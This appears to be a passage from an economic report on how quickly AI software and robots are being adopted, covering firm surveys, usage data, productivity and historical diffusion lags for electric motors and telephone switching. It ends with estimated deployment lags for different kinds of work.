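A robot that works in one factory may fail in the next, and developers rarely test for this. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck in robotics to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining. In September 2026 Figure ran one of the largest tests of transfer so far. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there "without any new training", as its founder Adcock (2026) put it.

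The robot had three tasks: putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, folding towels and making a bed. Figure had trained it on all three, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding. A trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't finish the whole task, even if it put away 12 toys out of 13, or if a person had to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the test.

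Figure's new model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reported. A version with the same design and training on the three jobs, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in only 9% of trials. Figure also reported that the new model matched its predecessor's success rate at a single familiar site with half as much task-specific data.

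Completing 56% of its jobs in an unfamiliar home is a strong result for a robot, but few people would pay much for one that leaves nearly half of them unfinished. Rivière and Denain suggest that a home robot priced at about $20,000 would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. To reach that level, Figure would have to cut its robot's failure rate from 44% to below 10%, across a wider range of chores than those involving toys, towels and beds.

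The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they don't see speed as the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. However, a robot that is four times slower, like the Figure humanoid they watched sorting packages, does only five hours' worth of human work in that time. To match one eight-hour shift, it could be at most 2.5 times slower. Long hours don't help where the robot has to keep pace with a moving line, though slowness may not matter to a homeowner who is out while the robot works.

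### Missing capability or slow adoption?

For driverless cars, most of the delay before 2020 came from missing capability. In 2010, no city could have bought a working robotaxi service. After 2020, Waymo was still learning to drive in denser traffic, but it was also waiting for permits in California. Since about 2024, most of the delay has come from adoption, as the company has to obtain vehicles, build depots and win approval in one place after another. It still needs new capabilities to handle snow and foreign road rules.

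Humanoids are delayed mostly because they still lack the necessary capabilities. Mercedes and BMW were willing to try them in 2024, before they could do much. Agility's customer is paying for them, and factories already have experience with robots, so employers are unlikely to be ignoring a machine that is ready. The slow spread of humanoids so far is therefore weak evidence of how long adoption will take once they work.

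Waymo's later cities suggest that expansion to new sites could be quick. Every car can benefit when one car's experience improves the shared model, so Waymo didn't have to repeat in Tampa the years it spent on rare events in Phoenix and San Francisco. Figure's test gives some reason to expect the same of robots, because its robot relied mostly on data from elsewhere when working in homes it had never entered. If this continues, the lag could be months at the hundredth site even if it was many years at the first.

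But robotaxis have advantages that most robots lack. Roads have similar markings and rules from city to city, Waymo owns the cars, and passengers don't have to reorganise anything. A factory robot has to fit each owner's parts, machines and safety rules. A shared model could make programming much cheaper, and perhaps fixtures too, but each owner would still have to pay for guarding and decide that the robot is worth buying. Factory robot deployments should therefore speed up less at later sites than Waymo's did, unless one company owns many similar sites, as Amazon does.

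Machines that run the same model also share its faults. California took all of Cruise's driverless cars off its roads after a single crash, and a serious accident with one humanoid could likewise take every robot running the same software out of service.

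## How fast is AI software being put to work?

Individuals have adopted AI software very quickly and firms fairly quickly, but it still does only a small part of most firms' work. About a quarter of American firms used it in autumn 2026, and very few had handed whole tasks over to it. Software development has changed the most, but even there the number of finished products has grown much less than the amount of code.

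| Measure | Recent figure | Who answered, and what they were asked |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | 57% | American adults, on whether anyone in their household had used it in the past two months (June 2025) |
| Firms that use AI at all | 25% | American employers, on any use in the two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI | About 4% of a 40-hour week | Senior executives in four countries, on their own use (published February 2026) |
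| Tasks handed over to AI | About 2% of firms have replaced any task | American employers, on the previous six months (November 2025 to February 2026); the 2% is a rough calculation |

### People who have tried it

The 57% comes from a Census Bureau survey that asked about household use of AI, but USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) presents it as the share of Americans who have used AI. Two parents could therefore be counted as users because their teenager used AI for homework. About 21% of respondents reported using AI as an assistant for work, and 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person.

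For workplaces, a better guide is a quarterly survey of individuals, in which about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs at the end of 2025. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares this with two other American figures from the same few weeks. The Census Bureau reported that about 18% of firms used AI, and the Atlanta Fed reported about 78%. All three figures come from a Federal Reserve note (2026). The Census Bureau counts a landscaping company with ten workers the same as a bank with 40,000. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees, so if the bank's executive reports any use of AI, all 40,000 employees count toward its figure.

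### Firms that use it at all

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 employers every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million. The share of firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump must have been use that the old question left out, such as drafting emails.

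On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Growth was roughly 50–65% a year within each series, but joining the two would make adoption appear to have grown almost sevenfold in three years. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that firms surveyed between November and January expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July.

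The question changed again on 19 October, after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence, and the bureau began asking whether firms used "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions. The first two results from the new question were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the old trend. But *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The new question also lists more specific examples, such as coding and forecasting, which could prompt more firms to say yes. Comparing results from before and after the October change is therefore a little risky, because the new wording could raise or lower the reported share.

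Small firms lag behind large ones much less in using AI than in using robots. Averaged over six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four, by Willison's calculation. The smallest firms were slightly ahead of those with five to 19. In the 2022 census, the largest manufacturing plants were about 25 times as likely as the smallest to have a robot, but the largest firms are less than twice as likely as the smallest to use AI. This difference is consistent with fixed costs holding back small factories, because a sole trader can subscribe to a chatbot without designing a robot cell. AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. In May, it was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

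European figures are higher than American ones. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. That one-year rise of 11 percentage points is larger than the share of German manufacturing plants that had acquired robots by 2018, after more than five decades. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports an even larger rise of 17 points. Leaving out the smallest American firms would close little of the gap with Germany, since only 22–28% of American firms with 10 to 99 employees used AI. But the American question covers just two weeks and may miss occasional users, so the gap is weak evidence that German firms are far ahead.

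Some widely quoted figures describe much narrower groups than businesses as a whole. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the underlying figure is 55.9% of businesses whose payments go through Ramp, a corporate card provider. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites the Ramp figure alongside a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations. More than a third of the survey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Neither figure represents the typical firm, though Ramp's is based on recorded spending rather than respondents' recollections.

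### How much of the work it does

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms' use of AI and their own. It found that 69% of the firms were actively using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

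Executives may not be representative of other workers. Junior staff probably use AI more than their bosses, but most workers were not using generative AI for their jobs in late 2025, so the share of all working hours spent using AI could be above or below 4%.

AI use is also narrow within firms. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used generative AI in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so some workers were apparently using it on their own initiative, and managers don't always know about it.

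AI companies' usage records don't depend on people's memory or guesses. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. They measured use in output tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. Total use grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and use by organisations that were already customers in June 2025 grew about fourfold. If the June total is 1, overall use rose by 6 and existing customers' use rose by 3, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using it more and half from new customers.

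These customers' use was doubling about every four and a half months, much faster than any adoption rate in the surveys. Growth in use also sped up in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, regardless of how long they had had the product. If firms deepened their use mainly by gradually learning to work with AI, growth should have sped up at different times for long-time and newer customers. A better model or product is a more likely cause. Depth of use can therefore jump when the technology improves, at least in firms that already have it.

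But a fourfold rise in tokens doesn't mean four times as much work, because newer models may write longer answers. The records also leave out employees' personal accounts and other companies' products. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject.

Chatterji and colleagues used the same records to look at 1,764 organisations six months after they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. At the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff about 11%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. In a typical week, more than half of users wrote documentation or other technical text with ChatGPT, and nearly half did technical computer work. Almost all of this use was ordinary chat, with little use of agents that carry out work by themselves, so it looks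 like a great many people were using ChatGPT as a tool for parts of their jobs.

Among American public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, while the median non-customer had 424. But larger customers used the product less per employee, so adoption figures weighted by employment are especially likely to exaggerate how much work it does.

### Tasks handed over

Automation requires a machine to do the task itself, and there is much less evidence of that. The Census Bureau asked firms using AI whether they had used it in the past six months to supplement or replace employees' tasks, or create new ones. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 51.5% chose "none of the above".

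Bonney and colleagues report that 91% of firms used AI to supplement tasks and that 66% used it only for that. Since more than half of the firms using AI reported no effect on tasks, those percentages must refer only to the 48.5% that did report one. About 44% of firms using AI therefore supplemented tasks with it (91% of 48.5%). In North Carolina, replacing tasks was about a quarter as common as supplementing them. If that ratio holds nationally, about 11% of firms using AI had replaced a task, or 2% of all firms. Even if we start from the 23% of firms where workers used AI, and assume that every firm that did more than supplement tasks had replaced one, the share of all firms would be under 4%.

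Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of firms that had replaced tasks had done so for only a small number. About 10% of the businesses that received the survey responded during this period, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the survey would miss widespread automation only if firms that had automated were far less likely to respond. Small and medium-sized European companies look similar. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reported that, in a survey for the European Commission, 42% used AI or software that helps manage workers, but most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions.

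Anthropic's usage data seem to show the opposite. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified 77% of business use through its API as automation. The API lets a company's own software send work to Claude, Anthropic's model. In the Claude app, the figure was about 50%. The share of app conversations in which people delegated a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in the winter of 2024–25 to 39% in August 2025.

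The two results are compatible because Appel and colleagues measured the share of AI use that consists of delegation, while the Census figures describe the share of firms where AI has taken over a task. A firm can delegate 77% of its AI use while using AI for very little of its work. Anthropic's definition of automation is also broader than this report's. It includes a person who asks Claude for a complete letter, reads it and sends it, which is still a person using a tool. API use is closer to automation as defined here, since software can call the model with nobody watching, but Anthropic can't see whether someone checks the result.

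The most common API tasks tended to cost more than the rarer ones, which Appel and colleagues interpret as a sign that firms care more about what the model can do than about its price. Firms also pay for much more than the model, including the work of connecting it to company data. These figures are more than a year old and describe early adopters, so firms may now weigh capability against price quite differently.

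### Software development, the fastest case

Programmers took up AI early. Coding was the largest use of Claude in August 2025, at 36% of conversations. From the previous winter to that August, the share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Code suits AI because it is already text on a computer, tests can catch many mistakes, and a bad change is usually easy to undo, all of which lower the reliability threshold.

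*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The order led to one of the clearest cases of AI changing the output of a whole workforce.

The doubling in pull requests may overstate the increase in work done, because developers with a target for pull requests can reach it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Since the share of changes reversed stayed constant, the number of reversals also doubled, and someone had to find each error. If the same people review twice as many changes in the same number of hours, each change gets half as much attention, and some errors may surface only much later.

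Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion either. A change must be reviewed, tested and approved for release before it reaches users, and people still do much of that work at the same speed as before.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *c* of the time needed for a release, that AI makes the coding *f* times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

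1 / (1 − c + c/f)

A 180% increase in coding means *f* is 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, *c* has to be about 0.36, so the two findings are consistent if coding was a little over a third of the work. On the same assumptions, instant and free coding would raise releases by only 56%, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other steps.

The real process is more complicated, since teams can review one change while writing another and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases. The 180% figure is also the top of the range. Whatever the exact numbers, measuring only the step that AI speeds up will exaggerate the gain to the whole organisation, and further automation becomes most valuable in the remaining steps. AI can already review and test code, so the 30% could rise considerably once companies trust it to do so. The lack of a matching rise in downloads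 may be harder to fix, because users have limited time for new software.

Productivity gains also tend to be smaller in normal business than in the laboratory. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on generative AI and found gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller still when researchers simply observed firms adopting AI. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. These studies mostly tested models that are now old, but the reason for the pattern probably still applies. In a trial, the researcher has already removed the bottlenecks before and after the task.

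### Why productivity may fall before it rises

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. One possible explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff, reorganise its data and redesign its procedures. This work creates something valuable that the firm's measured output doesn't include, so measured productivity falls at first. It rises later, when the firm starts to benefit from the new way of working, so a graph of it looks a bit like the letter J.

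In an example with made-up numbers, a firm has 100 workers who each produce $200,000 of output a year.

| Year | Workers busy reorganising | Extra output from each of the others | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 0% | $200,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0% | $184,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | $211,200 |
| 3 | 0 | 15% | $230,000 |

An economist who looked only at year 1 would conclude that AI had made the firm 8% less productive. In year 3 the same economist would credit AI with the full 15% and overlook the earlier investment that made it possible. A firm can also lose actual output during the change, for example if the new system disrupts production, which deepens the dip.

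The best evidence that this happens with AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses in 2017 and 2021. It covers AI used in production, which mostly predates language models. Adoption was associated with a fall in productivity of 1.33 percentage points. But firms choose whether to adopt, and those expecting to benefit most tend to go first. Correcting for this raised the estimated short-run fall to about 60 percentage points.

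The two estimates are so far apart that the size of the dip is very uncertain. A 60-point fall would be ruinous for most factories, so it seems unlikely to describe a typical adopter. But plants using AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which fits a costly reorganisation.

Older businesses suffered most of the losses. About a third of these came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, that had previously helped them. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time than the others, which is the upward part of the J. But this holds only for businesses that survived, so if some early adopters failed because of AI, the recovery looks better than it was.

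Old plants were about as likely to have robots as young plants of the same size, but an old business that adopts AI apparently has more old habits to change than a young one. Large, established firms are also the most likely to use AI, so gains across the whole economy may be slow to appear.

The J-curve can't yet explain the missing gains from chatbots, because it predicts a dip in productivity and most executives saw no change. If they use AI for an hour and a half a week, light use is enough to explain the missing gains. The J-curve may become important when firms start to rebuild their work around AI. A survey at that point could find productivity falling in the firms that are making the most progress. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which suggests that few were planning such a change.

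### Is AI spreading faster than computers or the internet did?

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the internet or the personal computer. Appel and colleagues point out that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and most American homes didn't have a personal computer until 20 years later.

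AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that workers were adopting AI for their jobs about as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. By their comparison, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC. About 41% used generative AI at work at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT, so AI has probably pulled ahead since their study. But the survey questions differ, and AI is much easier to try because it arrived on computers and internet connections that people already had, whereas in 1984 a company had to buy a computer for each user.

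How quickly firms have adopted AI depends on the starting date used. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AI Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of American firms in 2018 used any of five AI-related technologies, including machine vision and self-driving vehicles for warehouses. Eight years later, a quarter of firms used AI, under a broader definition. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 halves that time, but it treats firms that had used machine learning for years as if they were starting from nothing.

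There is no good evidence that people use AI more deeply at work than they used computers in the 1980s. Surveys then asked whether people used a computer, not for how many hours, so the two can't be compared directly. But a typist or bookkeeper who got a computer often worked on it for most of the day, while the typical executive now spends 1.5 hours a week with AI. Only software developers clearly use AI as the normal way to do their job, as office workers came to use computers. The fourfold growth among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers in nine months suggests that other occupations could follow quickly, but it started from a low level, and most of it was still people asking questions and using the answers themselves.

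## How long is the lag likely to be, judging by past technologies?

Electric motors in American factories were doing half of the work they could do about 37 years after the first working example, and automatic telephone switches took about 44 years to reach that point. More recent technologies have spread to new countries sooner. Together with the evidence on reliability, cost and current use, this history suggests an AI deployment lag of roughly one to six years for software work in technology firms, five to 20 for ordinary office work, 10 to 35 for regulated work and 12 to 40 for factories. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how quickly a working system will spread from the first firms to the rest.

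### Electric motors and the layout of factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when that did not suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and one breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

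*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity replaced this system. An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Early buyers usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories began to arrange their machines in groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Factories later adopted "unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. They passed 50% in about 1920, 37 years after the first one. A few old plants kept using shafts until the 1960s.

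Saving energy was a weak reason to switch. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Unit drive saved more energy, but it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

Factories gained much more from a better layout. With unit drive, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, and cranes could move materials through the space where the shafts had been. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had already chosen electricity, so a typical factory would probably have gained less. But even a 5% gain would have been worth several times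 as much as the coal.

The economist Paul David has used this history to explain why computers were slow to raise productivity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) links a surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of unit drive, about 40 years after Edison's first power stations. Factories could buy motors long before that, but they got the full benefit only after redesigning production around them. However, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright) doesn't attribute the surge to technology alone, so not all of it was a delayed effect of electrification.

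Robots seem to need less redesign, since old American plants are about as likely to have them as young ones of the same size. AI in offices is a closer parallel to electrification, because a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves its procedures alone is like the factories that bought a motor and kept the shafts.

David also compared how quickly the two technologies spread. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factories' mechanical power. Computers' share of the services that businesses get from their equipment made the same climb in about 18 years, although the last few of those years are extrapolated. David thinks this comparison overstates how much faster computers spread, because the motors that mattered most for productivity spread more quickly than electric power as a whole. He also warns against using the electric motor's curve to predict the computer's,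 because the computer's path depends on decisions that people have yet to make.

### Why telephone operators lasted until 1978

Connecting a telephone call seems easy to automate, since an operator found out whom the caller wanted and plugged a wire into the right socket. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this, but AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not replace its last local operators until 1978.

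Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used AT&T's archives to find out why. The company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no better than operators and little cheaper. By about 1917, machines could match operators for speed and accuracy. AT&T then advised its subsidiaries to install them in large cities, where it expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The first dial telephones in its network, the Bell System, went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Automatic switching covered 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Around 1940, people warned Congress that the whole telephone service would be mechanised "in a few years", but the remaining 40% took another 38 years.

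Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to everything else that depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped confused callers and handled emergencies. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, as well as staff to maintain the machines. Big-city telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until the company put letters next to the digits. Customers also had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the work themselves.

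AT&T had plenty of money, expert engineers and its own equipment factory, so lack of money or knowledge can't explain the delay. It was also a regulated monopoly, and a company with competitors might have moved faster. But Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because AT&T could use that investment to justify higher prices.

Independent companies automated earlier than AT&T. In 1910, about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers had automatic service, mostly through independents in small towns and rural areas, according to the Richmond Fed. Some of these companies had an added reason to automate, because village switchboards were hard to staff around the clock. The independents also had much less to reorganise than AT&T. This fits the idea that AT&T was slower because switching was tied to its other work, but it also means automatic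 switches were good enough for some places well before 1917.

After 1919 the main obstacle to automatic switching was profitability. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers can make about a billion connections. Operators therefore became expensive in large cities, while a small exchange needed only a few and had little to gain from automating. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching spread as the equipment improved and local markets grew.

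Hybrid corn and antibiotics spread quickly, and farmers and doctors did not have to change much about how they worked to use them. Some uses of AI may be like this, such as a fraud detector that adds a warning to a payment system a bank already uses. An agent that takes over all of a company's supplier payments is more like the telephone switch, because purchasing, accounting and auditing all depend on how clerks currently make those payments.

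### Ten years for the major firms

Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that important new techniques in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries generally took more than ten years from their first commercial use to be taken up by all the major firms. Later studies found much the same in chemicals and other industries, although some techniques took decades and some firms copied the first user very quickly.

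These ten years don't include any time the technique spent in the laboratory. They end when the last major firm begins to use the technique, which may be long before it does most of the work there. But waiting for every major firm is a stricter standard than waiting for half of them. By Mansfield's count, robots took about 12 years to reach just half of the major potential users in the average American industry, so they spread more slowly than most of the techniques in this summary.

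Mansfield's explanation is mainly economic. Firms adopt a technique sooner when they expect a higher return, and large firms tend to adopt before small ones even if the return is the same. Techniques spread more slowly when they cost more to introduce, demand new knowledge or require several organisations to cooperate. But firms that start late tend to replace their old methods faster once they begin, so a low adoption rate today doesn't mean the remaining firms will change equally slowly.

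### Have lags become shorter?

The best evidence that lags have shortened comes from research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that a technology invented ten years later than another took about four years less to reach countries. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, extend that work to 25 technologies and estimate how long each took to get from invention to first use in a given country. They infer the date of first use from the shape of the country's later growth in use. The average lag across all technologies and countries was 44 years, ranging from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 16 for personal computers and seven for the internet.

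For Western countries, the fitted trend is

ln(lag) = 3.67 − 0.0081 × (year of invention − 1820)

The trend line gives a lag of 39 years for a technology invented in 1820 and about ten years for one invented in 1983, the internet's invention date in the data. Extending the line to 2022 gives a lag of under eight years, although the data include no technology that recent.

The trend probably exaggerates how much lags have shortened. The data end in the early 2000s, so a technology invented in 1983 appears in a country's figures only if it arrived there within about 20 years. The data therefore miss recent technologies that spread slowly but include nineteenth-century ones that did. Comin and Mestieri also dropped about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly because the records didn't cover the early years of a technology's spread. But they cite other evidence that lags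 have shortened. In a study of the United States, mostly of consumer goods, the time for a quarter of potential users to adopt a technology fell during the twentieth century.

Arrival in a country is also only the start of deployment. AI software reached most countries almost at once over the internet, so the lag before arrival is already over for many uses. The later stages are harder to predict. Comin and Mestieri report that the logistic curve fitted poorly in 53% of 3,921 records of how heavily a country used a technology, often because the maximum level of use kept rising.

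| Historical evidence | What the figure measures | Years | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | First factory motor to half of driving capacity | About 37 | The full benefit required a new layout |
| Automatic switching in the Bell System | First automatic exchange to half of the network | About 44 | Other work depended on the operators, and small exchanges had little to gain |
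| Important techniques in several US industries | First commercial use to use by all major firms | Usually more than 10 | Returns, costs and firm sizes differ |
| 25 technologies across countries | Invention to first use in a country | 44 on average | Newer inventions reach countries sooner |

### What the successes leave out

All of these technologies succeeded, so the historical averages apply to an AI system only if it eventually succeeds too. Historians rarely calculate a deployment lag for a machine that never caught on, because the lag has no end date. If ten technologies each took 30 years to spread and another ten never did, a study of the successes would report a lag of 30 years, but a technology picked at random from all 20 at the start would have had a 50% chance of never spreading.

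The choice of cases can also make lags look longer than they typically are. Economists have written a lot about electric motors and telephone switches because their slow spread is puzzling. A technology that everyone adopted within five years leaves less to explain, so it is less likely to become a famous example.

The lag also depends on the start date, which people choose in hindsight. A straight line between the figures for 1930 and 1940 suggests that automatic switching reached half of the Bell System in about 1936. That is 47 years after Strowger's invention and 44 after the first automatic exchange opened in 1892, but only 19 after the machines matched AT&T's operators. Nobody in 1892 could have known that AT&T would need another 25 years to reach that match. For AI, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 will overstate the lag for tasks that no system could do until 2026.

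### Adding up the stages

A demonstrated capability first has to become a usable product that is reliable enough for the work. Each firm then has to install it, and the product has to spread from the first firms to the rest. In the telephone network, developing a reliable enough product took 25 years from the first automatic exchange. AT&T's first installation took about two more years, and the spread to half of the network took another 17.

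Some of these stages can overlap. A company can start selling a system that passes difficult cases to people, then improve it while it is in use. The Postal Service did this with its address reader. Most firms can also install a system while it is still spreading to others, so only the installation time at the firm that brings adoption to half adds to the total. Regulated work allows much less overlap, because a company often has to prove that a system is safe before anyone can rely on it.

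A simple way to allow for this is to count half of the time needed to reach the required reliability, or all of it in regulated work:

lag = product + counted reliability time + installation + spread

The ranges below are in years and cover only tasks that machines eventually do in at least half of the workplaces where those tasks arise. All of the ranges are judgements, some based on better evidence than others.

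| Setting | Usable product | Needed reliability | Installation at one firm | Spread to half of firms | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software work in technology firms | 0.25–1 | 0.5–2 | 0.25–1 | 0.5–3 | 1.25–6 |
| Ordinary office work | 0.5–2 | 1–8 | 0.5–2 | 4–12 | 5.5–20 |
| Factories | 1–4 | 2–8 | 0.5–2 | 10–30 | 12.5–40 |
| Regulated or safety-critical work | 1–4 | 3–12 | 1–3 | 5–15 | 10–34 |

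The estimated lag is shortest for software because AI developers make coding products themselves, their customers already work on computers, and tests catch many errors. The upper figure of two years for reliability is close to the 22 months that METR's current trend implies for going from 50% to 99% success.

In office work, the range for reliability is one to eight years. One year is for tasks where mistakes do little harm, and eight is the slowest pace that OpenAI's figures for its own delegated research imply. The range for spread is four to 12 years and draws on the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, in which AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months. If every firm eventually uses AI, a logistic curve through those two points reaches half of firms around the start of 2029, six years after ChatGPT came out. But the survey figures count any use of AI, and only about 2% of firms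 had handed over a task. The four-year figure therefore assumes that firms with AI accounts will find it easy to add new tasks. The 12-year figure is Mansfield's for robots.

For factories, the lower figure for spread is a little shorter than the time Mansfield's robots took. The upper figure is longer than the roughly 21 years electric motors took to go from under 5% to half of the capacity for driving machinery, because robots have spread more slowly than motors did. For regulated work, the main guides are medical AI and robotaxis. Robotaxis took 13 years to go from a contest in traffic to a public service, and they still operate in only a small share of American cities.

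### Which stage matters most?

Office work is a good example because its range is wide and it covers many jobs. Using a middle value for each stage gives a lag of 12 years. The last column shows how the total changes if one stage takes its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Stage | Middle value | Years counted | Basis | Total if only this stage changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
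| Usable product | 1 year | 1 | Judgement | 11.5–13 |
| Needed reliability | 4 years | 2 | Extrapolated trends; the overlap is a judgement | 10.5–14 |
| Installation at one firm | 1 year | 1 | Judgement | 11.5–13 |
| Spread to half of firms | 8 years | 8 | Judgement, guided by surveys and Mansfield | 8–16 |
| Total | | 12 | | 5.5–20 if all change together |

The time to spread among firms changes the total lag by eight years, more than twice as much as reliability does. If a perfectly reliable model came out tomorrow and nothing else changed, the lag would fall only from 12 years to ten. If one organisation owned all the workplaces and could switch them over in a year, the lag would fall to five years. The Postal Service owned all its workplaces, and its reader was handling half of all handwritten addresses about a year after the national rollout.

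This result depends on the overlap. Counting all four years of reliability improvement would raise the middle estimate to 14 years. The slowest evidence on reliability, the MIT team's study of workplace tasks, implies that getting from 50% to 99% success could take up to 16 years. With no overlap, 16 years would bring the total to 26, and reliability would account for more of the lag than spread. That is probably too pessimistic for current systems, but it could be right for office work in which mistakes are expensive and hard to detect.

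In regulated work, the two stages contribute about equally to the range between the lowest and highest totals, with reliability accounting for nine years and spread for ten. In factories, spread accounts for 20 of the 27.5 years in the range.

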